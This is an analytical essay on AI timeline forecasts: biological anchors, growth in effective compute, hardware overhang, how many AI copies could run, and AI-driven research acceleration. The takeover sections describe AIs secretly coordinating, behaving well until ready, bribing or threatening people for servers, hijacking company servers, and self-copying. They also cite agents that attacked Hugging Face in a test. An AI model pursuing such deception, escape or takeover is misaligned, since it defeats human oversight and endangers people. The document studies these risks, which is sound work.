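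The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra was sceptical, because on this theory the game-learning model would have cost less than $3 million to train, yet nobody had trained one.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each about as complex as a tiny worm and doing 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

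| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 35% together with long horizon |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | see short horizon |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights come from a summary by Epoch AI. Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

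### What developers can afford

For the other half of the calculation, Cotra projected that from 2025 on, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, and better methods would halve the required computation every two to three years. Together, these trends would make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, with the falling price of computation accounting for about 31 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

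Each trend eventually levels off. Spending stops growing at 1 per cent of the largest economy's output, a limit suggested by the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Price-performance improves by six orders of magnitude by 2100, half the progress of the previous sixty years, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. Cotra thought prices could keep falling even if chip design stalled, because manufacturers could spread their development costs over many more years of sales.

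*Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports a forecast that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's projection, progress in chips and methods doesn't accelerate as AI improves. A 2023 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra also worked, included the ways AI could speed up that progress. Davidson starts from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in the 2020 economy. Such AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. He then estimates how long it would take to reach 100 per cent.

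Davidson guessed that the second milestone needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. A simple extrapolation of human investment gives about eight years between the two milestones, and a fuller simulation that includes more of the bottlenecks gives twelve. The time falls to five years when AI also automates part of the research on software and chips and enlarges the economy that pays for that research.

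Davidson also ran the simulation many times with different assumptions. The median was about three years, and the middle 80 per cent of results ran from under one year to more than twelve. The median is shorter than five years partly because a low requirement for full automation rules out a large gap.

With Cotra's distribution of training requirements, Davidson's model moves the median date for full automation from 2053 to 2043. Faster research explains only part of this ten-year shift, because Davidson also allowed larger budgets and let developers make up for a weaker model by using more computation to run it.

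### Checking the inputs

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data, and Alexander reported the results in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. They had come close on spending and chip prices. Their larger error was expecting better methods to add about 30 per cent a year to effective compute, when Epoch AI's figure was 200 per cent (a tripling). A smaller error was leaving out the growing length of training runs. Overall, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they expected.

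Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as twelve orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the target is about 10³⁵, close to the medium-horizon anchor. The time needed is:

**years = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)**

Growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year (12 ÷ 0.556), which gives a date of 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 12 years (12 ÷ 1.029), which gives 2032.

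The slower rate still gives a date ten years before Cotra's median, mainly because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Growth of 3.6-fold a year for five years and 2.5-fold a year after that gives 2048, and her limits on each trend push the date later.

Nearly all of the difference between 22 and 12 years comes from algorithmic progress. Raising only that input in Cotra's forecast, to threefold a year, cuts the time to 13 years. She based her estimate mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She then lowered it to about 1.3-fold because researchers can't work directly on the efficiency of a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Without that adjustment, the time would have been 18 years. The remaining error came from using image classifiers as a guide to frontier AI. Cotra had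 warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

Other forecasters did worse when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including 80 with excellent forecasting records, about several of Cotra's inputs in 2022. Even their highest estimate for the cost of the largest training run by 2025 was about $70 million. Using their answers would have moved Cotra's median from about 2050 to about 2090.

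Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model puts full automation around 2030. The new growth figures, which Alexander credits for the earlier date, by themselves moved it only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's more subjective judgement that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Crox lowered the requirement for full automation 5,000-fold to match.

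The threefold figure for algorithmic progress is uncertain. If better methods contributed only a factor of two a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would take 14 years, and with a factor of ten they would take less than 8. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also objects to treating all such progress as an exponential trend, because part of it is tuning for particular hardware and model sizes, which can produce only limited gains.

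### The contribution of cheaper chips

Chip price-performance has grown by 49 per cent a year, so on a logarithmic scale its share of the growth is

**ln 1.49 ÷ ln 10.7 = 0.40 ÷ 2.37 ≈ 17 per cent**

Cheaper chips therefore supply about 17 per cent of the growth, better methods 46 per cent, and larger budgets and longer runs the remaining 37 per cent. If falling chip prices were the only source of growth, the twelve orders of magnitude would take 69 years. If chip prices stopped falling but the other trends continued, they would take 14 years instead of 12.

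By the same arithmetic, the 2026 shortage hardly changes the forecast date. A one-off 40 per cent rise in the price of computation delays growth in effective compute by less than two months if budgets keep growing and methods keep improving at their old rates.

This may understate the importance of chips, because the other factors partly depend on them. Developers need computation to test new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this equation for the level of algorithms *A*, where *E* is the computation used for research:

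**d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ**

A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and λ measures how much extra computation helps. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so halving the growth rate of research compute eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress. Cheaper chips account for about 31 per cent of the 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute that Crox used. If research compute grows equally fast, cheaper chips also indirectly account for 31 per cent of algorithmic progress, and their share of total growth rises from a sixth to nearly a third.

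That is close to an upper limit for this effect, because the equation treats computation as the only input to research and leaves out the researchers. But the share could also rise because budgets can't grow faster than the economy for ever. Once they stop growing, effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, and cheaper chips supply 27 per cent of that growth even if they don't speed up research.

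### Do brains constrain AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected Cotra's method entirely. He argued that the computation a brain uses places no useful limit on a machine that works differently, and that the decisive advance might be a new idea whose effect can't be expressed as a multiplier on computation. A chart of engine power, for example, would not have shown when, between 1900 and 1920, people would learn to build aeroplanes. Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

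Alexander replies that no such idea had appeared by February 2026. Progress came from building data centres and improving known methods, much as Cotra had assumed. He sees one recent break in the trends, in 2024, when reasoning models began to handle much longer tasks, but considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. He concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

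A critic on LessWrong replied that reasoning models are what Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement therefore came from longer reasoning, which Cotra's calculation doesn't measure. Another reader objected that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, but Redwood Research's comparison of AI and human costs is evidence against this.

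Still, a change of this size is small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning training produced a tenfold gain, which is one order of magnitude, or about a year of growth at the recent rate. The estimate covers only a few kinds of task, and later reasoning models have gained more.

The same critic attacked the averaging of anchors. Rough estimates work when the errors are small and independent. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give a product that is wrong by a factor of four or five. But if one guess is unconnected to the truth, the product is too. The critic sees no reason why the computation done by ancient worms should bear on how to build AI.

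Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, and the table of weights supports him. The weighted average of the medians lies between 10³⁴·⁵ and 10³⁵, almost exactly at the medium-horizon anchor. This means the forecast depends on that one anchor, and the average matching it is no evidence that the anchor is right.

A better defence is that the choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast. The next table starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes that growth never slows.

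| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but at the faster growth rate they are only twelve years apart. Yudkowsky's objection still stands if current methods would fail with any amount of computation. The twelve-year figure also assumes that growth continues, and reaching the evolution anchor would require budgets or methods far beyond anything that exists today.

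Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier defended the idea of tool-like AI, accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful. He argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors help to limit the range of plausible dates. The calculation assumes that developers train one enormous model, which is an unusually brute-force approach, so a cheaper route would bring the date forward. But the calculation can only limit how late AI could come if training data and everything else a developer needs keep up with computation.

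### A model with two or three important inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist criticised Cotra's long report on different grounds, arguing that it mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, there will eventually be enough for any method of developing AI, including simulating evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that calculating when the threshold will be reached is still informative. Falling chip prices also turned out to matter less than nostalgebraist thought, since they account for only a sixth of recent growth in compute.

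Nostalgebraist argued more broadly that a complicated model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. For example, he said the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and this proved to be the model's most damaging mistake.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* identifies a related fault, which is that Cotra gave a full probability distribution for the computation required but only single numbers for prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Her final probabilities therefore left out much of the uncertainty about growth. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made the same complaint and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.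 A range for algorithmic progress that included threefold growth would have raised that chance considerably.

### From human-level ability to takeover

None of these dates is a forecast of takeover, because Cotra's threshold is economic and Davidson's is a share of tasks. Davidson thinks AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. But his model can't predict when AI will understand its own situation or become superhuman at deception, although both may accompany the abilities it does track.

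AI could become able to take over before it can do every job. An AI doesn't need to be good at tax law or nursing to break into computers, manipulate people and copy itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out a coordinated intrusion when AI was far from replacing every worker. Slow adoption would also delay the economic effects of AI more than the danger, since a model can be capable of harm before most companies have found a use for it.

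A takeover could also come later. An AI that only matches human professionals would face people aided by similar AI systems. It would need enough chips to run many copies of itself, and would depend on people to maintain power stations and factories until robots could. These obstacles become less serious as AI improves beyond the human level, which Davidson expects to happen less than a year after full automation.

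Takeover requires AI systems whose objectives conflict with what people want, and compute trends don't show whether developers will build such systems. A compute forecast can at most suggest when it will no longer be safe to assume that AI is too weak to take over.

### Forecasts in 2026

At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute had reached the equivalent of roughly 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods by late 2026. That is beyond the lifetime anchor and about a year short of the short-horizon one. Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor already refuted, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and the world hasn't been transformed. But he is comparing METR's measure of how long a task takes a person with Cotra's horizon, which is instead the length of experience needed to judge a change during training. Cotra suggested that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to long tasks,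 so success at long tasks doesn't count against the short-horizon anchor.

In February 2026, Alexander put most serious forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later dates came mainly from people who expected current methods to fail. In 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027* and includes Daniel Kokotajlo, kept Cotra's idea of a required amount of effective compute but dropped the biological anchors. The group extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate programming. According to Alexander, they guessed that AI would start seriously improving itself once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months.

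When Alexander wrote, the best models were close to handling tasks that take a person one working day. Reaching two weeks would take a little over three doublings, and reaching three months would take six. At the rate Redwood Research found, one doubling every three months, that would take 10 to 18 months, putting the date between the end of 2026 and the summer of 2027. The calculation is fragile. Alexander warns that the group's guess may not correspond to the same length on METR's scale, and a critic's correction to an earlier version of the group's model moved its median by about nine months.

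Ege Erdil, an economist and AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Erdil gave compute-based models a good deal of weight but thought they probably missed important obstacles. In a November 2026 debate with other AI researchers, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

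## Spare hardware and the number of AI copies

Compute trends may suggest when the first human-level AI will arrive, but what happens in the months after that depends largely on how many copies of it people can run. *Counting AGIs* tries to estimate that number for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. According to the paper, the world would change little if only a few copies could run, but a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

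### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that the number of AI copies depends on which ingredient of human-level AI arrives last. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) briefly explains why.

If the software is ready before the hardware, someone will build the first human-level AI as soon as a big enough computer exists, and that computer will be close to the largest anyone can afford. One copy will take up nearly all of it, so a second copy will need a second such machine. The number of copies can grow only as fast as people can add hardware. If performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, a fixed budget will pay for twice as many copies after 1.7 years.

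If the hardware for human-level AI is ready before researchers have the necessary idea, computers will keep getting cheaper until the idea arrives. If it comes twenty years late, the money that would once have bought enough hardware for one copy will buy enough for about 2,900, and they can all start within days of the breakthrough. Bostrom later worried about this hardware overhang. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI could come early and gradually or late and suddenly, but that it was hard to make a coherent case for it coming late and gradually.

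In 2010, AI progress seemed to be limited more by ideas than by hardware. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected that the necessary ideas have to come one after another, so that 10,000 researchers can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. Since then, much larger training runs have produced much better models, which suggests that hardware was limiting progress more than it seemed.

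That should be reassuring if, as in the 2010 argument, we compare only the hardware people have with the hardware needed to run one copy. But the argument leaves out the hardware needed to create the AI, which for today's models is far more than one copy needs to run.

### Why training leaves hardware to spare

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, about two to predict the token and four to calculate how the parameters should change. Generating a token takes only about two. The compute used for a training run could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size.

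The compute needed to train a model on 15 trillion tokens would be enough for that model to write 45 trillion. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates from the speed of human thought that a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens is a working year's thinking for 750,000 people. So even a developer that trains the first human-level AI as soon as it can afford to will have the hardware to run a great many copies once training ends.

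Karnofsky applied this idea to Cotra's forecast in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that a developer uses 10³⁰ FLOP to train a human-level AI around 2036, and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run:

**10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years**

The training compute could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is roughly 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. If training took only six months, the hardware used for it could run about 600 million copies at once.

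The table shows how many copies could run for a year. This number is proportional to the training compute and inversely proportional to the compute needed to run each copy.

| Training compute | 10¹³ FLOP/s per copy | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 32 million | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |

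The top row is the size of xAI's Grok 4 training run, the largest that Epoch AI lists, though developers rarely publish the size of their runs and newer ones may be larger. Effective compute had already reached about 10³⁰ FLOP by late 2026, but only physical hardware can run copies. A developer that reaches human-level AI through better methods will have far less spare hardware than Karnofsky assumed, unless those methods also reduce the compute needed to run the model.

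Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for running one copy comes from estimates of the brain, but today's models offer a rough check. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, and reports that GPT-5 typically needs between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Keeping pace with one person therefore takes between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Karnofsky's figure is towards the top of that range, so it looks conservative for work GPT-5 can do, though it may be much too low for work GPT-5 can't do. If a developer reached human-level ability by having a model reason a hundred times longer, it could run only a hundredth as many copies.

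The calculation also assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. Epoch AI puts utilisation for running models at 5 to 30 per cent. If utilisation is 40 per cent in training but only 10 per cent when running the model, Karnofsky's 300 million copies become about 80 million. That is still a very large number, and the choice between the rows of the table affects the estimate much more.

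### From numbers to takeover

Bostrom's takeover scenarios involve an AI far more intelligent than any person, but Karnofsky argues that human-level ability would be enough if there were enough copies. He supposes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. Hundreds of millions of skilled AI copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so their number might soon reach billions. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of experts on another planet who attack human civilisation using only the internet.

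Because people could switch off the servers, Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one site that is safe from shutdown. They might bribe, threaten or persuade people to rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to still do the company's work. From such a base they could recruit more allies, build robots and develop weapons. Until then most of them would behave well, just as people planning a revolution wait until they have a real chance.

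The electricity required casts doubt on Karnofsky's suggestion that a huge population of AI copies might fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy and 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 runs four copies. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 11 megawatts and could run 40,000 copies. Running 300 million copies would take about 84 gigawatts, more than forty times OpenAI's total. Unless chips become far more efficient, most of the copies would have to stay in large data centres that people own and can disconnect, so deceiving or winning over the owners would matter much more to the AIs than having a secret base.

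Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the AIs cooperate with each other instead of with their owners, but that is a big assumption. Although the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves without being told to, they were a small minority of those in the test, and their goal was close to the one OpenAI had set. The number of copies affects how dangerous hostile AIs could be, but it isn't a reason to expect hostility, a question Karnofsky leaves to other essays.

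### The hardware of 2026

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Karnofsky's training run would occupy nearly 80 million H100s for a year, so it was out of reach even for someone who controlled every AI chip in the world.

AI computing capacity is growing fast, but more slowly than it was. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before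 Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

The number of agents these chips can run has grown faster than their arithmetic speed. Li (2026) reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed rose only 2.6-fold. An agent on a long task has to keep a lot of text in the chip's memory and consult it for each new token. Li's index therefore measures how many agents a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in memory, which gives much more weight to memory size and speed. By this measure, one GB300 can serve as many agents as eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article about the index on the Russian technology site iXBT.

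The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. Epoch AI checked it against an actual AI model, Kimi K3, and found that a GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because its model gives only a 2.2-fold gain from the GB300 to Rubin.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, could write on the Blackwell systems sold by the end of 2025, which hold about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate is 20 billion if each request comes with 8,000 tokens of text and 500 million if it comes with 128,000. At 35 tokens per second for each session, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest acceptable speed, the systems could run 570 million simultaneous sessions, or copies, in the first case and 14 million in the second. The lower figure is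 the better guide to agents on long projects. Karnofsky's method misses this fortyfold difference because it counts only arithmetic.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of the fast memory that limits chip production to estimate how many AI agents could run in the near future. It estimates that the hardware made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models. Because agents work nights and weekends, they would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could postpone this growth, and that there may not be enough work for so many agents.

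So there will be enough hardware to run about as many AI copies as Karnofsky describes, even if no one does a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. But it will belong to many owners. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

In 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute was already running models for users. If OpenAI stopped all training and research and used the freed compute to run models too, it could run only about 2.3 times as many copies as before, assuming each copy needed a similar amount of compute. The AI population would therefore grow much less abruptly after the first human-level AI than in the 2010 argument. The abilities of each copy would improve suddenly, though, if OpenAI replaced millions of limited agents with millions that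 could do anything a remote worker can.

### Busy chips can change jobs

In May 2026 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argued in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that the overhang had become a shortage. He uses "overhang" more broadly than Shulman and Sandberg did. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips quickly. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work already happened on computers. AI companies could therefore expand very fast.

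Newman thinks these reserves are now running out. He cites forecasts that AI will take most of the world's memory production in 2026 and most of its advanced chip production by 2030, after which capacity can't keep growing at its recent rate. Some of his growth figures are inconsistent. He says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but also that it doubles every seven months, which gives only about 170-fold. Epoch AI's growth rate supports the lower number.

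The evidence for a shortage itself is better. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token use grows about tenfold. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from small, cheap models. But rental prices also rose, and Anthropic cut its customers' usage limits at busy times.

There can be an overhang even when no chips are idle, because chips already in use can be switched to a different model. Unlike the special chips in Deep Blue, which were tied to chess, an AI chip will run almost any model whose parameters someone loads into its memory. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can deliver in 40 seconds. Adapting the software to a new kind of model takes longer, but probably days or weeks rather than the years it takes to build a data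 centre.

Companies already move hardware between jobs on a large scale. In 2026 xAI rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora to free computing power for other work, according to Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*. If a new system earned much more per chip-hour than existing ones, its developer could outbid other users for hardware. A shortage makes this more expensive and long contracts slow it down, but neither would stop an AI that had broken into the servers.

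A shortage therefore limits how much cheap hardware a newcomer can get, but not how much hardware exists. Newman's case does weaken one version of the overhang argument, in which a developer's computers sit unused until a breakthrough. It is also a reason to expect slower growth in the number of copies later, since factories have less spare capacity to convert.

### A more efficient kind of AI

Everything so far assumes that the first human-level AI will cost about as much to train and run as today's large models. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects it to need far less computation. He thinks that language models will not reach human level, and that the first AI to do so will use a learning method closer to the brain's, which researchers have yet to discover. He also thinks it may take little further research to get from a version that looks unimpressive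 to one that surpasses people.

If Byrnes is right, software is again the bottleneck and hardware is plentiful, as Shulman and Sandberg feared. The data centres that companies built for language models would be the overhang, the spare hardware on which the new system could run. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy and 40 per cent utilisation, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 80 million copies. If training needed only a few hundred chips, a small group could create the system, and people tracking developers' budgets would have no warning.

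The brain shows that efficient intelligence is possible. A person uses about 100 watts in all, less than a tenth of what one H100 and its share of a data centre draw, and becomes competent with far less text than a language model is trained on. But this doesn't show that researchers are close to finding a similarly efficient method, or that it will suit computer chips. Large language models also keep improving, so a brain-like system might appear in a world that already has very capable AI, and would then cause a smaller jump in capability. Compute trends can't settle these questions, because they measure progress only in known methods.

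### Would a pause make the jump larger?

Some people who worry about AI have argued that the overhang is a reason to develop it quickly. If developers stop training larger models while manufacturers keep making chips, the first training run after the pause can be much larger than the last one before it, and its developer can run many more copies of the resulting model. Without a pause, the best AI always needs a good share of the available hardware, so each advance is fairly small and society has time to adapt. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for moving fast.

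The amount of hardware that would build up during a pause in training depends on who keeps buying it. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of 20 million H100s, so sales that year came to about 13 million. The next table covers a hypothetical two-year pause starting at the end of 2025. Its last column expresses the growth in hardware as months of ordinary progress, based on the fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

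| Chip sales during the pause | Stock after two years, in H100s | Growth | Progress stored up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps tripling each year | 180 million | 9-fold | 16 months |
| Sales stay at the 2025 level | 47 million | 2.3-fold | 6 months |
| No sales | 20 million | none | none |

Without a pause, training compute would have grown 25-fold in those two years. Even in the worst case, the jump leaves developers behind where they would otherwise have been, so the pause still delays them, but it removes the chance to get used to the intermediate models. The middle of the table is probably more realistic than either end, since companies would still want chips to run their existing models but would lose one of their main reasons to buy more. If research on methods continued at its usual pace of threefold a year, it would multiply effective compute by another factor of nine, though researchers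 who couldn't do large experiments would probably progress more slowly.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares reject the case for racing in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue, among other things, that racing doesn't remove the overhang, because training takes so much hardware that finishing a run frees enough to run many copies. This argument uses the same arithmetic as Karnofsky's, and it is a good answer to anyone who expects the best AI to fill the world's computers. It is less convincing when developers already use nearly half their compute to run models.

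They also expect thresholds. The step from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual by human standards, but too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might design better algorithms and chips that soon made it possible to run a thousand faster successors. If so, small improvements in hardware could lead to large jumps in ability. The human example shows that such a threshold can exist, but gives little evidence of where it would lie for AI.

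Their main objection is about what people would do with the time. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI care about what its developers intend, and that a rapid series of smarter models won't teach them. Supporters of gradual progress think researchers learn most from studying the models they hope to control. This disagreement matters more than the size of the jump. If two years of safety research without new models would achieve little, even six months of stored-up progress is a serious drawback, but if that research could solve the problem, sixteen months would be a minor one.

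Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman went on to build enormous amounts of new hardware, which they take as proof that his argument was an excuse. His motives don't affect whether the argument is sound, but the new hardware does point to a weakness in it, because most spending on chips is a result of the race itself. If the race had paused in 2023, there would have been much less hardware to misuse in 2026.

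Past technologies give some reason to doubt that a pause in AI would end in a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological trends, looked for technologies in which progress stopped for a while and then jumped back to its old trend, and found no clear example. But most technologies are poor comparisons, because people would keep buying computers for other purposes during a pause in AI, while they would have little reason to stockpile rocket engines during a ban on rockets.

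AI's own past is a closer match. By Moravec's account, the computers AI researchers used fell far behind the best ones between 1960 and 1990. When researchers got better machines, the gap closed over many years, and programs improved steadily. Newman's overhang of factories and text also took years to use up, even with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But nobody in either case had a finished method that needed only more hardware, as developers would at the end of a pause in training.

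In 2010 Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as one way to prepare for a late breakthrough, but he doubted that anyone would want to. He also suggested speeding up the development of AI software, so that human-level AI would come before hardware became plentiful, or promoting the simulation of human brains, which he expected hardware to limit. He admitted that neuroscience might also hold up brain simulation, which would then have its own hardware overhang.

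A pause that left the chips in place would also risk letting an AI spread across the spare hardware. Karnofsky considers a world that has human-level AI but cautiously gives it only a tiny part of the available computing power, a situation Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers, or persuaded a few people to rent them, could copy itself, earn money and pay for more copies. It could spread faster if more hardware had accumulated by then, and the rentals might look like those of an ordinary trading firm.

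## AI research done by AIs when computation is scarce

A developer that can run hundreds of thousands of AI copies could put them to work on AI research. If they find better algorithms, the same chips can run more copies or better ones, which can look for further improvements. The loop Solomonoff described in 1985 depended on cheaper hardware, but this one can run on existing chips, so it could move much faster than anyone can build chip factories. A software intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress of this kind on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It would leave people little time to discover that an AI's objectives conflict with theirs before a far more capable version replaced it.

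AI research done by AIs may never lead to runaway progress, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because testing an idea takes computation that the AIs can't produce by thinking.

### When the loop speeds up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example in which one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, after which the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. At that rate, even an endless series of doublings would fit within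 eight months, so the example must stop being realistic before then.

The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Eth and Davidson express this with a number *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. On fixed hardware, each doubling of software takes

**2^(1/*r* − 1)**

times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. "Software" here includes ability as well as efficiency. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as twice the number of copies would.

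If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 3, the fifth takes less than five days. If *r* is 0.7 instead, progress eventually fizzles because each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

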